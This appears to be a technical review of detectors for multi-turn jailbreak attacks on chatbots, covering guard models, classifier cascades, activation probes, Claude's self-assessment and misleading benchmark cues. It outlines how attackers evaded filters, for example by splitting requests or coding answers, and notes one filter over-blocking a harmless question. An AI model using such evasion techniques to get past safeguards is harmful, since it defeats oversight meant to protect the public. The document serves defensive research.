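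The term meant to discourage length shortcuts also had odd effects. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.881 on the original benchmark but raised it from 0.829 to 0.931 on the paraphrased one. Every session in both benchmarks has eight user turns, so the number of turns could not have been a useful shortcut. Changes this large suggest that a single training run is weak evidence of how good the design is.

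CRA-Net's speed also depends on whether one counts the time spent computing its three signals. The recurrent network alone takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-exchange session on an ordinary processor. Computing the signals takes 73 milliseconds per exchange at that length, and this rises to 1,743 milliseconds at 128 exchanges because the software recomputes them over the whole conversation each time.

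## What do guard models and the chatbot's own assessment offer instead?

CRA-Net discards the text of the conversation to keep the detector small. A service can instead give the whole transcript to a language model large enough to follow it, either a dedicated guard model or a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. The chatbot itself can also assess the conversation just after replying.

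### How a guard model produces a label

Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two widely used families of guard models. Their generative versions write their answer one token at a time, as a chatbot does. The input is a single text containing instructions, usually with a list of forbidden categories, followed by the transcript, with the speaker marked before each message. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a category code to an "unsafe" answer. A prompted judge works much the same way, except that whoever sets it up writes the policy into the prompt and can also request a score or an explanation.

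Before writing a word, the model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. The raw scores for the two labels, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, give a probability that a service can use like an encoder's output:

$$p(C) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

If the raw scores are 1.0 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe", then $p(C) = 0.27$. The model would most likely write "safe", but a service with a threshold of 0.2 would still raise an alarm. A judge that returns only the word has no threshold to adjust, so the service would have to rewrite the prompt to change the false-alarm rate.

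The prompt can matter as much as the model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) ran seven judges on the same replies. Two of them used Claude Haiku 4.5 with different prompts, and their labels agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.033, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges also differ greatly in how readily they flag replies. On a later test set, one of the two Haiku judges flagged 25.1% of replies and missed 0.6% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% and missed 65.8% of the harmful ones.

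### What a judge costs

Given the full transcripts from Mishra and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini separated all 120 test attacks from the 120 benign twins, in both the original and the paraphrased version. On a larger version with five attack families, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model had an AUROC of 0.996 and the smallest Qwen3Guard 0.992. Neither was trained on the benchmark, but Llama Guard did much worse on attacks that people had written. These near-perfect scores probably owe more to the benchmark than to the judges' ability. GPT-4o-mini had written the paraphrases it was judging, and Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model, missed more than a fifth of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' test.

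Mishra and colleagues estimate that this judge costs about $0.0003 and takes one to three seconds per session, and conclude that nobody could deploy it even at moderate scale. The price alone doesn't support that, since a million sessions would cost $300. Judging after every exchange costs more because each check processes the history again. For eight exchanges of equal length, the judge processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ exchanges' worth of text instead of 8, which raises the bill for a million sessions to about $1,350. The delay is a bigger obstacle if the check has to finish before the user gets a reply. Privacy is also an obstacle, because the service has to send full transcripts to an outside company.

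A guard model on the service's own machines avoids the privacy problem and can be fast. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for an eight-exchange transcript, only slightly longer than CRA-Net takes to compute its signals for one new exchange. Mishra and colleagues mention about 1.2 seconds for Qwen3Guard, but their table of timings has no measurement for it. If that figure is right, size can't explain the difference, because that model has only 0.6 billion parameters.

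Jeon and colleagues found a much larger gap between encoders and guard models. They timed two encoders from the Ettin family and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on a server with eight graphics processors that cost $22.03 an hour. The last column is calculated from that price and the measured speed.

| Model, eight conversations at a time | Checks per second | Median time | Cost per million checks |
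|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 244.8 | 3.6 ms | $25 |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 101.3 | 9.4 ms | $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.3 | 718 ms | $4,700 |

The encoders are certainly cheaper, but a better serving setup would probably narrow the 187-fold difference in speed between the first and last rows. Llama Guard 4 ran 1.1 checks per second with one conversation at a time and 1.2 with 64, although large batches normally make serving software much faster. It also cost more than 15 times as much per session as the GPT-4o-mini judge.

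### Can a small encoder replace the judges?

Jeon and colleagues trained the two Ettin encoders to reproduce the judges' majority label. They ran 9,968 prompts on 16 chat models, both directly and in three multi-turn forms: split requests, escalation, and fictional or professional framing. This produced 563,216 pairs of prompt and reply. The seven judges often disagreed on how to label them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement within a group, was 0.23 overall and only 0.095 on split requests. Jeon and colleagues therefore limited some training runs to pairs on which the judges largely agreed.

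The test set has 42,899 examples, with prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, and replies from four newer models.

| | Ettin, 150 million | Ettin, 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, all types | 42.2% | 14.6% |
| Missed attacks, split requests | 50.6% | 11.6% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 51.9% | 30.4% |
| Share of all examples flagged | 4.8% | 13.4% |
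| AUROC | 0.939 | 0.929 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that larger encoders cope better with harm spread over several turns. The other rows make this doubtful. The larger encoder flagged nearly three times as many examples as the smaller one, and about 70% of its alarms were false. Its false-alarm rate works out to about 10%, compared with about 2.5% for the smaller encoder. Its AUROC was slightly lower, so it was no better overall at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones. Much of the drop in missed attacks probably comes from flagging examples more readily, and the smaller encoder would also miss fewer attacks if its threshold were lower. The harmless examples here are mostly replies to adversarial prompts, so neither false-alarm rate applies to ordinary chat.

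It is also unclear what the test counts as harmful. Jeon and colleagues write that each example is labeled by its prompt, so a model's refusal of a harmful prompt would still count as harmful. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of the examples were labeled harmful. Labeling by prompt should give a far higher share, because AILuminate's prompts were written to elicit hazardous answers.

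Both encoders received only the final question and reply. In the split attacks, the attacker finished by telling the model to combine its earlier answers, so the final reply contained all the harmful material and an encoder had a chance to recognise it. An attacker who combines the answers elsewhere doesn't need to send that last message. The final exchange could then be identical to one in a harmless conversation, and no encoder, however large, could tell the two apart. This limitation comes from the choice of input, although Jeon and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of encoder-based approaches. Hu and colleagues' detector also uses an encoder, but it receives up to 24 turns.

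### Judging the reply in context

Anthropic ran into a related problem with its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, both trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got around this pair by scattering a request through a longer, harmless-looking text or by getting the model to answer in coded language. The output classifier had no access to the prompt that explained the code.

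Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then the reply as the model generates it, always with the preceding conversation in its input. They paid people to try to get both systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

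The vulnerability rate roughly halved, but the counts are small. At the old rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer by chance about one time in five. A stronger reason to give the classifier the context is that it can't distinguish a coded answer from an innocent one without the prompt.

### Saving computation in stages

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the two cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and a fraction $f$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

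$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

Their first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together they therefore used an average of $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage uses extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low.

The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations, the internal vectors it already produces while generating text. For Google's Gemma models, they estimate a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

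The training data has one label for each whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange open with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening toward 0.5, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. CRA-Net has a similar problem, and Mishra and colleagues handle it by giving later exchanges more weight. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by the probe's own score:

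$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j}}.$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average raw score over the latest 16 tokens, so a single odd token has little effect, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. If the averages at three positions are $-3$, $-3$ and $2$, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange low with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the position with the highest score, which is the probe's worst error. This suits a live filter, where a single false alarm can cut off the reply.

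### The refusal rate on production traffic

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. They ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, without acting on its decisions. It flagged 0.05% of queries and needed about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. In separate testing, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

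The 0.05% is unusually good evidence about false alarms because it comes from real users' queries. It includes correct alarms, so the share of queries with a false alarm is at most 0.05%. It covers only CBRN weapons, though, so it isn't comparable with Hu and colleagues' 2.8%, which comes from a detector for many kinds of harm and a test set with deliberate hard negatives. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each for a particular type of harm. False alarms add up across classifiers and over a conversation. At 0.05% per query, a user who sent 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one alarm if alarms were independent.

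Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier system. Much of that improvement came before the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of production queries. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the first cascade 0.036%. The final system refused slightly more than either, but it uses less compute and probably protects better. These rates come from different periods, so small differences between them may not mean much.

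A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but give no figure. Later filters can be stricter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" got a user moved from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic has since fixed that case.

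### A running state inside the chatbot

A plain probe scores each token using only the activations at that token. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) adds a running state that collects evidence as the reply grows. It takes activations from several of the chatbot's layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. One version uses these activations to update a GRU, the kind of recurrent network that DeepContext and CRA-Net use. Another keeps several moving averages that decay at different rates, so both the latest phrase and the longer trend affect the score.

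PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total running time of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large chat model. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, its average F1 on text prompts was 0.836, close to Qwen3Guard's. The server creates a new state for each request, so earlier turns affect the score only through the text that the chatbot processes for the new request. PGuard can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, with a separate reasoning model checking whatever it flags.

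### The chatbot assesses its own conversation

A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the chatbot's computation, but it outputs only scores. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reuses the same computation to get a fuller assessment. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction to the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

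Self-assessment saves computation by reusing the chatbot's key-value cache. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the keys and values computed for a conversation stay the same when more text follows, and the server can store them. For a 2,000-token conversation, a separate judge must process all 2,000 tokens plus its policy, while self-assessment with a 30-token instruction and a 30-token answer processes only 60 new tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computation on production traffic was under 2%. It adds that users don't see the assessment and that it doesn't enter the later conversation.

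Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessment with the output of a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. With false positives at 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, and nobody independently verified which conversations were harmful. An attack that both systems miss doesn't count against self-assessment, and a harmless conversation that both flag counts as a success. An attack that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. The true detection and false-alarm rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

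Training may also have raised the agreement. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had the full safety rules. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, correct labels and a priority score close to the stronger model's. If the reference classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes as the stronger model, Claude has learned to make them too.

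Another objection, from O'Shei (2026) in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, is that a jailbreak that has just persuaded the model to help may also distort its assessment. However, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half, so a model can recognise a harmful request that it has failed to refuse. A separate judge isn't fully protected either, because its input includes the attacker's messages.

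Still, the results against determined attackers are much weaker. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block replies in real time would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which attempts are blocked, then rephrase and try again. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for background monitoring, where attackers can't see what it flags.

### Checking every turn, reviewing flagged cases and auditing later

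A check on every turn must be fast enough not to delay the reply. Probes and PGuard suit this best, but they need access to the chatbot's activations. A company that builds its product on another firm's model usually lacks this access, so it would need a small encoder or a small guard model. To detect multi-turn attacks, either one must receive the conversation so far, so a guard model must process more text with each turn.

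A large guard model or prompted judge is better suited to reviewing cases that a cheaper detector has flagged. Running Mishra and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini judge on 5.5% of a million sessions would cost about $17, so a service could afford a much stronger judge. A delay of a few seconds also matters less when it affects only a small share of users. But the judge can't catch attacks that the first detector misses, so that detector's threshold has to be low enough to flag them.

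Self-assessment suits later audits, which can also combine evidence from different conversations. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with many high-risk flags to its safety team. Grouping could expose an attacker who splits a task across several sessions, as in the logs Talos read, provided that some of them look suspicious. It also makes a 1% false-positive rate more manageable. That rate means up to 10,000 mistaken flags per million conversations, too many for people to read one by one, but a single mistaken flag on an account need not trigger a review.

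A prompted judge could also audit stored transcripts from a period when a live filter was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, for example, that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

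## What misleading cues can a detector learn from its training data?

A detector learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with harm. If the test data have the same quirk, the detector will do well on the test too. The CoSafe rollouts, which Mishra and colleagues use as a stress test, are an extreme case. The 750 positives are gradual escalations with exactly three user turns each, while the 1,050 negatives have one each, so counting user turns gives an AUROC of 1.0.

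GPT-4o-mini, which judged the full text, had an AUROC of only 0.659. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the positives, it flagged 91% of the negatives, many of which are direct attacks that a judge should flag.

Mishra and colleagues' fixed weighted sum of topic drift, disclosure and declining refusal had an AUROC of 0.9999. Drift and declining refusal both depend on change between turns, which a one-turn conversation doesn't have. The negatives scored 0.000 on average and never above 0.018, so a threshold of 0.018 was enough to separate the classes. The same threshold flagged all 120 multi-turn ShareGPT chats in a sample.

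### Matching the lengths

Selecting a subset of CoSafe can't fix this, because its attacks and negatives never have the same number of turns. Mishra and colleagues therefore kept the 750 attacks and replaced the negatives with 132 ShareGPT conversations that also had three user turns, excluding any with unsafe keywords. The weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning that an ordinary chat scored higher than an attack in about 92% of pairs. Catching 90% of the attacks would have required flagging 97.7% of the chats.

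They attribute this to topic drift. An attacker who escalates gradually has to stay near one subject, because each request builds on the last. Someone using a chatbot for everyday tasks might ask for a recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet. Suppose the attack has a drift of 0.2 and the everyday chat has a drift of 0.8. The weighted sum halves each drift value and multiplies it by 0.35, so drift adds 0.035 to the attack's score and 0.14 to the chat's.

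A later test suggests that this wasn't the main cause here, though it can happen. Mishra and colleagues compared the same 750 attacks with 222 ShareGPT conversations, again with three user turns each. The weighted sum did just as badly (AUROC 0.063), but drift alone reached 0.616, so it ranked the attacks slightly higher than the ordinary chats. Something else in the sum must have given the ordinary chats higher scores, most likely the disclosure signal, which has the largest weight and rises when replies mention people, organisations and places.

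Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.917, but the detector would then flag people for staying on one subject or mentioning few names.

CRA-Net, trained with a penalty for encoding length, had an AUROC of 0.992 on the 132-chat test. Mishra and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 45% at a detection rate of 90%. The two figures can't describe the same scores, because that false-alarm rate would limit the AUROC to about 0.955. The threshold may have come from other data. The attacks and the chats also came from different collections, so the network could have scored well by distinguishing the collections.

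### Separating length from shape

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore (No. 742), measured how much of a detector's score came from length. Their classifiers use the shape of a conversation's path. An encoder turns each message into a vector $v_i$, which is a point in space, and the path connects the points in order. Two of the features are the path's total length and the distance between its ends:

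$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert.$$

If $D/L$ is close to 1, the conversation went almost straight from its start to its end. Other features measure whether the path circles back and when unusual values occur.

Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks, each at most eight exchanges long, against four models. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the successful attacks from the failed ones. An attack stopped as soon as a judge model counted it as a success, so successes took 3.3 exchanges on average, while every failure ran to eight.

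The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991 when the number of exchanges was one of their inputs. Removing that input made almost no difference, because path length carried the same information. Three exchanges contain six messages, with five steps between them, while eight exchanges contain 15 steps. If the steps are about the same size, the longer conversation has a path about three times as long.

Ozmen and Majumdar then cut conversations to their first six exchanges, which left 2,926 conversations of equal length. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and classifier. Some of the remaining signal was present early, since one classifier still had an AUROC of 0.61 with only the first two exchanges. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.57 on all six exchanges and 0.49, about chance, on the first two.

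They estimate that length accounted for 95% of the original separation. The calculation assumes that length and shape are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in both classes. AUROC then depends on a distance $d$ between the classes:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d^2 = d_{\text{length}}^2 + d_{\text{shape}}^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to $d = 3.35$, and the best result at equal length, 0.700, corresponds to $d_{\text{shape}} = 0.74$. Shape therefore contributes $0.74^2 / 3.35^2$, or about 5%, and length contributes the rest.

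The 95% figure is only rough because every failed attack has exactly eight exchanges, so their lengths aren't normally distributed. The two AUROCs also come from different samples. Judging by the published counts, the six-exchange sample kept nearly all the failures but only about 640 of 5,200 successes, and those were unusually slow. The fall from 0.991 to 0.70 is still strong evidence that the first result was mostly due to conversation length.

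The same program wrote the user's side of every conversation in the data, always with a harmful aim, so the remaining signal can't be a sign of malicious intent, although Ozmen and Majumdar describe it that way. It is a weak sign that an attack will work. Because the data contain no benign conversations, they can't be used to measure false alarms on ordinary chat.

### Topic, names and repeated sentences in CRA-Bench

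A detector cannot use the number of turns as a cue in CRA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues' benchmark of eight-turn attacks and benign twins. Version 0.1 has 200 attacks and 200 twins in each of three attack families: split requests, gradual pressure on the model to give way, and privacy attacks that piece together a profile. A single program generated both the attacks and the twins by inserting topics and names into sentence templates.

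Each twin shares its attack's general topic, but one may move further from that topic than the other. The table gives the AUROC within each family on the 240 test conversations.

| Score | Split requests | Gradual pressure | Privacy attacks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift alone | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.553 |
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.598 |
| Weighted sum without drift | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.672 |
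| Weighted sum without disclosure | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.629 |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure on privacy attacks to names. The twins in that family are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks are about invented people. The name-recognition software finds more names in the twins. They say this inverts the disclosure signal, so a harmless history lesson appears to disclose more than an attempt to profile someone.

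Their own results suggest that drift is the bigger problem. Removing drift from the sum raised the AUROC from 0.159 to 0.678, while removing disclosure made the ranking worse. Perhaps a conversation about a historical figure covers more subjects than one about a person's job and whereabouts. The mismatch in names is still a flaw in the benchmark, because a network trained on it can learn that fewer names mean an attack.

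Drift alone separates attacks from benign twins almost perfectly within each family, but the direction varies. More drift indicates an attack in the first two families and a benign twin in the third, so the overall figure is close to chance. A network that can infer the family from its other inputs could apply the right rule to each and score almost perfectly without recognising harm. A version of CRA-Net without the disclosure and refusal-trend signals did reach an AUROC of 1.000, although its scores were so close together that its threshold flagged every benign twin.

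A detector can also learn to recognize the templates. Version 0.1 has only 75, and most appear only in attacks or only in twins, so recognizing one sentence can be enough to tell the label. The 1,200 conversations contain 9,600 user messages, but only 1,197 distinct ones, and the most common appears 200 times. There are only 464 distinct assistant messages. A random split of the conversations puts the same sentences in both the training and test sets.

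CRA-Net can memorise features of repeated replies even though it doesn't receive the sentences themselves. Its inputs include a reply's length and the number of names it mentions, and both are the same each time the reply is repeated.

Mishra and colleagues built version 0.2 to expose this kind of memorisation. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template, keeping the slots for names and topics, which turned 75 strings into 675. The generator drew from this larger pool, with the same families, topics and conversation length as before. The number of different user messages rose to 3,359, and the most common one now appeared 36 times. A detector that relied on the original sentences should do worse on this version, as CRA-Net did.

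### Recognising the source

Even without repeated sentences, a detector may be able to recognise which dataset a conversation came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this on about 105,000 single prompts from 18 datasets. A simple classifier using a language model's internal features identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for those eleven, the source determines the label.

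Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Of the 50 features with the most weight in an attack detector, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. But removing all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information. If so, researchers can't fix the problem by finding and deleting a few suspicious features.

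These were single prompts, but conversations have the same weakness and also contain the assistant's replies. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, Conf-Guard, partly on a set that combines attacks from MHJ with benign conversations from WildChat. They had a model write the assistant replies missing from MHJ, while the WildChat replies came from the chatbots people were using. A detector trained on such a mixture could learn to recognise the model that wrote the replies.

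The choice of benign conversations can also make a test easier, even for a detector that never trained on them. Sheta and colleagues scored the MHJ attacks against 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. Their three-turn gradient score had an AUROC of 0.98 on this test, but only 0.76 against 2,000 WildChat conversations with a spread of lengths similar to that of the attacks. The Gemini conversations were cleaner and shorter than the WildChat ones, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

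Real conversations can look more harmful than attacks. Sheta and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3 separated individual user turns in successful Crescendo attacks from those in WildChat, and found an AUROC of 0.14. The attackers wrote in neutral, formal language, while WildChat users sometimes write about sensitive or emotional subjects. A detector that has learned to treat alarming words as a sign of harm will score such conversations as more harmful than the attacks.

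### Remedies and what they leave uncontrolled

Giving both classes the same number of turns removes turn count as a cue, but reply length, which CRA-Net also uses, can still differ. Trimming conversations to a common length also changes the sample. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, it removed most of the jailbreaks that succeeded quickly. They recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths to show how large the gap is.

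In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a benign conversation for each attack, on the topic of the attack's first user turn and with a similar number of turns. They argue that a detector can then separate the classes only by how the conversation develops. But a gradual attack starts on a harmless subject, so the benign conversation may match the topic of only the attack's opening. Writing style could also reveal the class, because GPT-4o wrote all the benign conversations, while the attacks came from three other datasets.

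Yan and colleagues also regenerated any twin in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This keeps harmful material out of the benign class, but it also removes harmless conversations that look suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Their detector's false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0% therefore apply to benign conversations that had passed all three classifiers.

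Paraphrasing the templates makes memorisation harder, but CRA-Bench 0.2 still draws its training and test conversations from the same 675 strings. A paraphrased attack template is still an attack sentence, so a detector trained on this version could learn the larger set of sentences. Reserving some paraphrases of every template for the test set would make the test stricter. Neither step would affect the differences in drift and names.

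Removing near-duplicates can still leave misleading cues in the training data. Checks like the one Hu and colleagues ran catch copied text, but they can miss a template with a new name inserted, and they leave the source's style in place. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, but all of these were benign prompts shared between benign-only datasets. Deleting the copies would therefore leave the malicious datasets just as recognisable.

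**Using one source for both classes** is the most direct way to prevent a detector from using the source as a cue, but the result depends on how the source produces each class. CRA-Bench's separate templates still reveal the label even though it uses one generator for both classes. A single synthetic source also gives little evidence of how a detector will behave on real conversations.

Taking both classes from the same log of real conversations would avoid that problem, but attacks in such logs are rare. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English WildChat conversations and found 59 escalations that a moderation filter had flagged. They matched these with 59 benign conversations from the same log, and length alone still distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.68.

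## How are encoders trained to recognise attack types they have not seen?

Better data can remove some misleading cues, but no training set contains attacks that haven't been invented yet. An encoder trained on known attack families may learn features specific to one family, such as a role-play opening or a series of refusals followed by compliance. These features don't help it detect attacks that lack them. The aim is to keep only the features that distinguish attacks from harmless conversations in every family.

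### Gradient reversal

One way to do this is to penalise the encoder whenever its vector reveals the attack family. The technique comes from computer vision. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) trained a classifier on labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic images, for use on unlabelled images of another kind, such as photographs. It added a second classifier that learns to tell the two kinds apart, and updated the encoder to make that classifier fail.

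In jailbreak detection, attack families take the place of the kinds of image. The encoder turns a conversation into a vector $z$. From $z$, an attack classifier predicts whether the conversation is an attack, and a family classifier predicts which family it belongs to. Let $\theta_e$, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_f$ be the parameters of these three networks. With a weight $\lambda$ on the family loss, the objective is

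$$E(\theta_e, \theta_a, \theta_f) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta_e, \theta_a) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}(\theta_e, \theta_f).$$

Training looks for a saddle point, where the encoder and the attack classifier minimise $E$ and the family classifier maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_f$ means making the family loss small, so the family classifier becomes as accurate as it can. The encoder lowers $E$ by making the family loss large. With a learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

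$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}}{\partial \theta_e} - \lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}}{\partial \theta_e}\right),$$

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}}{\partial \theta_a}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}}{\partial \theta_f}.$$

Standard training software minimises one loss for all the parameters, but here the encoder has to increase the family loss while the family classifier reduces it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer passes $z$ through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, so the encoder gets a reversed gradient from the family loss while the family classifier still gets the ordinary one. The software can then make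 all three updates correctly by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}$.

This explains an apparent sign error in Mishra and colleagues' formula for CRA-Net, which adds the family loss and a similar length loss to the attack loss. They reverse both gradients before these reach the encoder, so the encoder's real objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} - \lambda_{\text{len}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} - \lambda_{\text{fam}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}.$$

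Take a single encoder parameter and leave out the length term. Suppose the attack loss has a gradient of 0.4, the family loss has a gradient of 0.5, and the weight is 0.3. The combined gradient is

$$0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.025, instead of 0.040 without the penalty. The penalty shortens the step because lowering the parameter makes attacks easier to detect but also makes the family easier to identify. If the family gradient were $-0.5$, the combined gradient would be 0.55 and the penalty would lengthen the step, because lowering the parameter would improve detection and make the family harder to identify.

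The family classifier has to keep training while the encoder trains. If it stopped, the encoder could raise the family loss by swapping the regions that two families occupy, even though the vectors would still reveal the family. A classifier that keeps training learns the new arrangement, so it does no better than random guessing only when the families' vectors overlap completely. With three equally common families, its loss is then $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

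The weight $\lambda$ can instead multiply the family loss, as in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a fuller account of the method. The layer then multiplies the gradient by $-1$. The encoder gets the same gradient as before, but the family classifier's gradient is also multiplied by $\lambda$. Under plain gradient descent, a small $\lambda$ therefore makes the family classifier learn slowly, and a weak classifier is easy for the encoder to fool.

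### Family-adversarial training in CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues call their family-adversarial version CRA-Net DA. Its family classifier is a small two-layer network that takes CRA-Net's state after the last exchange as input. With three families, they set the family weight to 0.3 and the length weight to 0.05. Each family has equal numbers of attacks and benign twins, so knowing the family does not by itself help to tell whether a conversation is an attack. In principle, the encoder could therefore discard information about the family without getting worse at detecting attacks.

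The table gives the AUROC of three versions of CRA-Net on both versions of the benchmark.

| Test conversations | No adversarial terms | Length term only | Length and family terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Original, split requests | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.534 |
| Original, gradual pressure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Original, privacy attacks | 0.561 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
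| Paraphrased, all | 0.931 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Paraphrased, split requests | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.735 |
| Paraphrased, gradual pressure | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Paraphrased, privacy attacks | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.979 |

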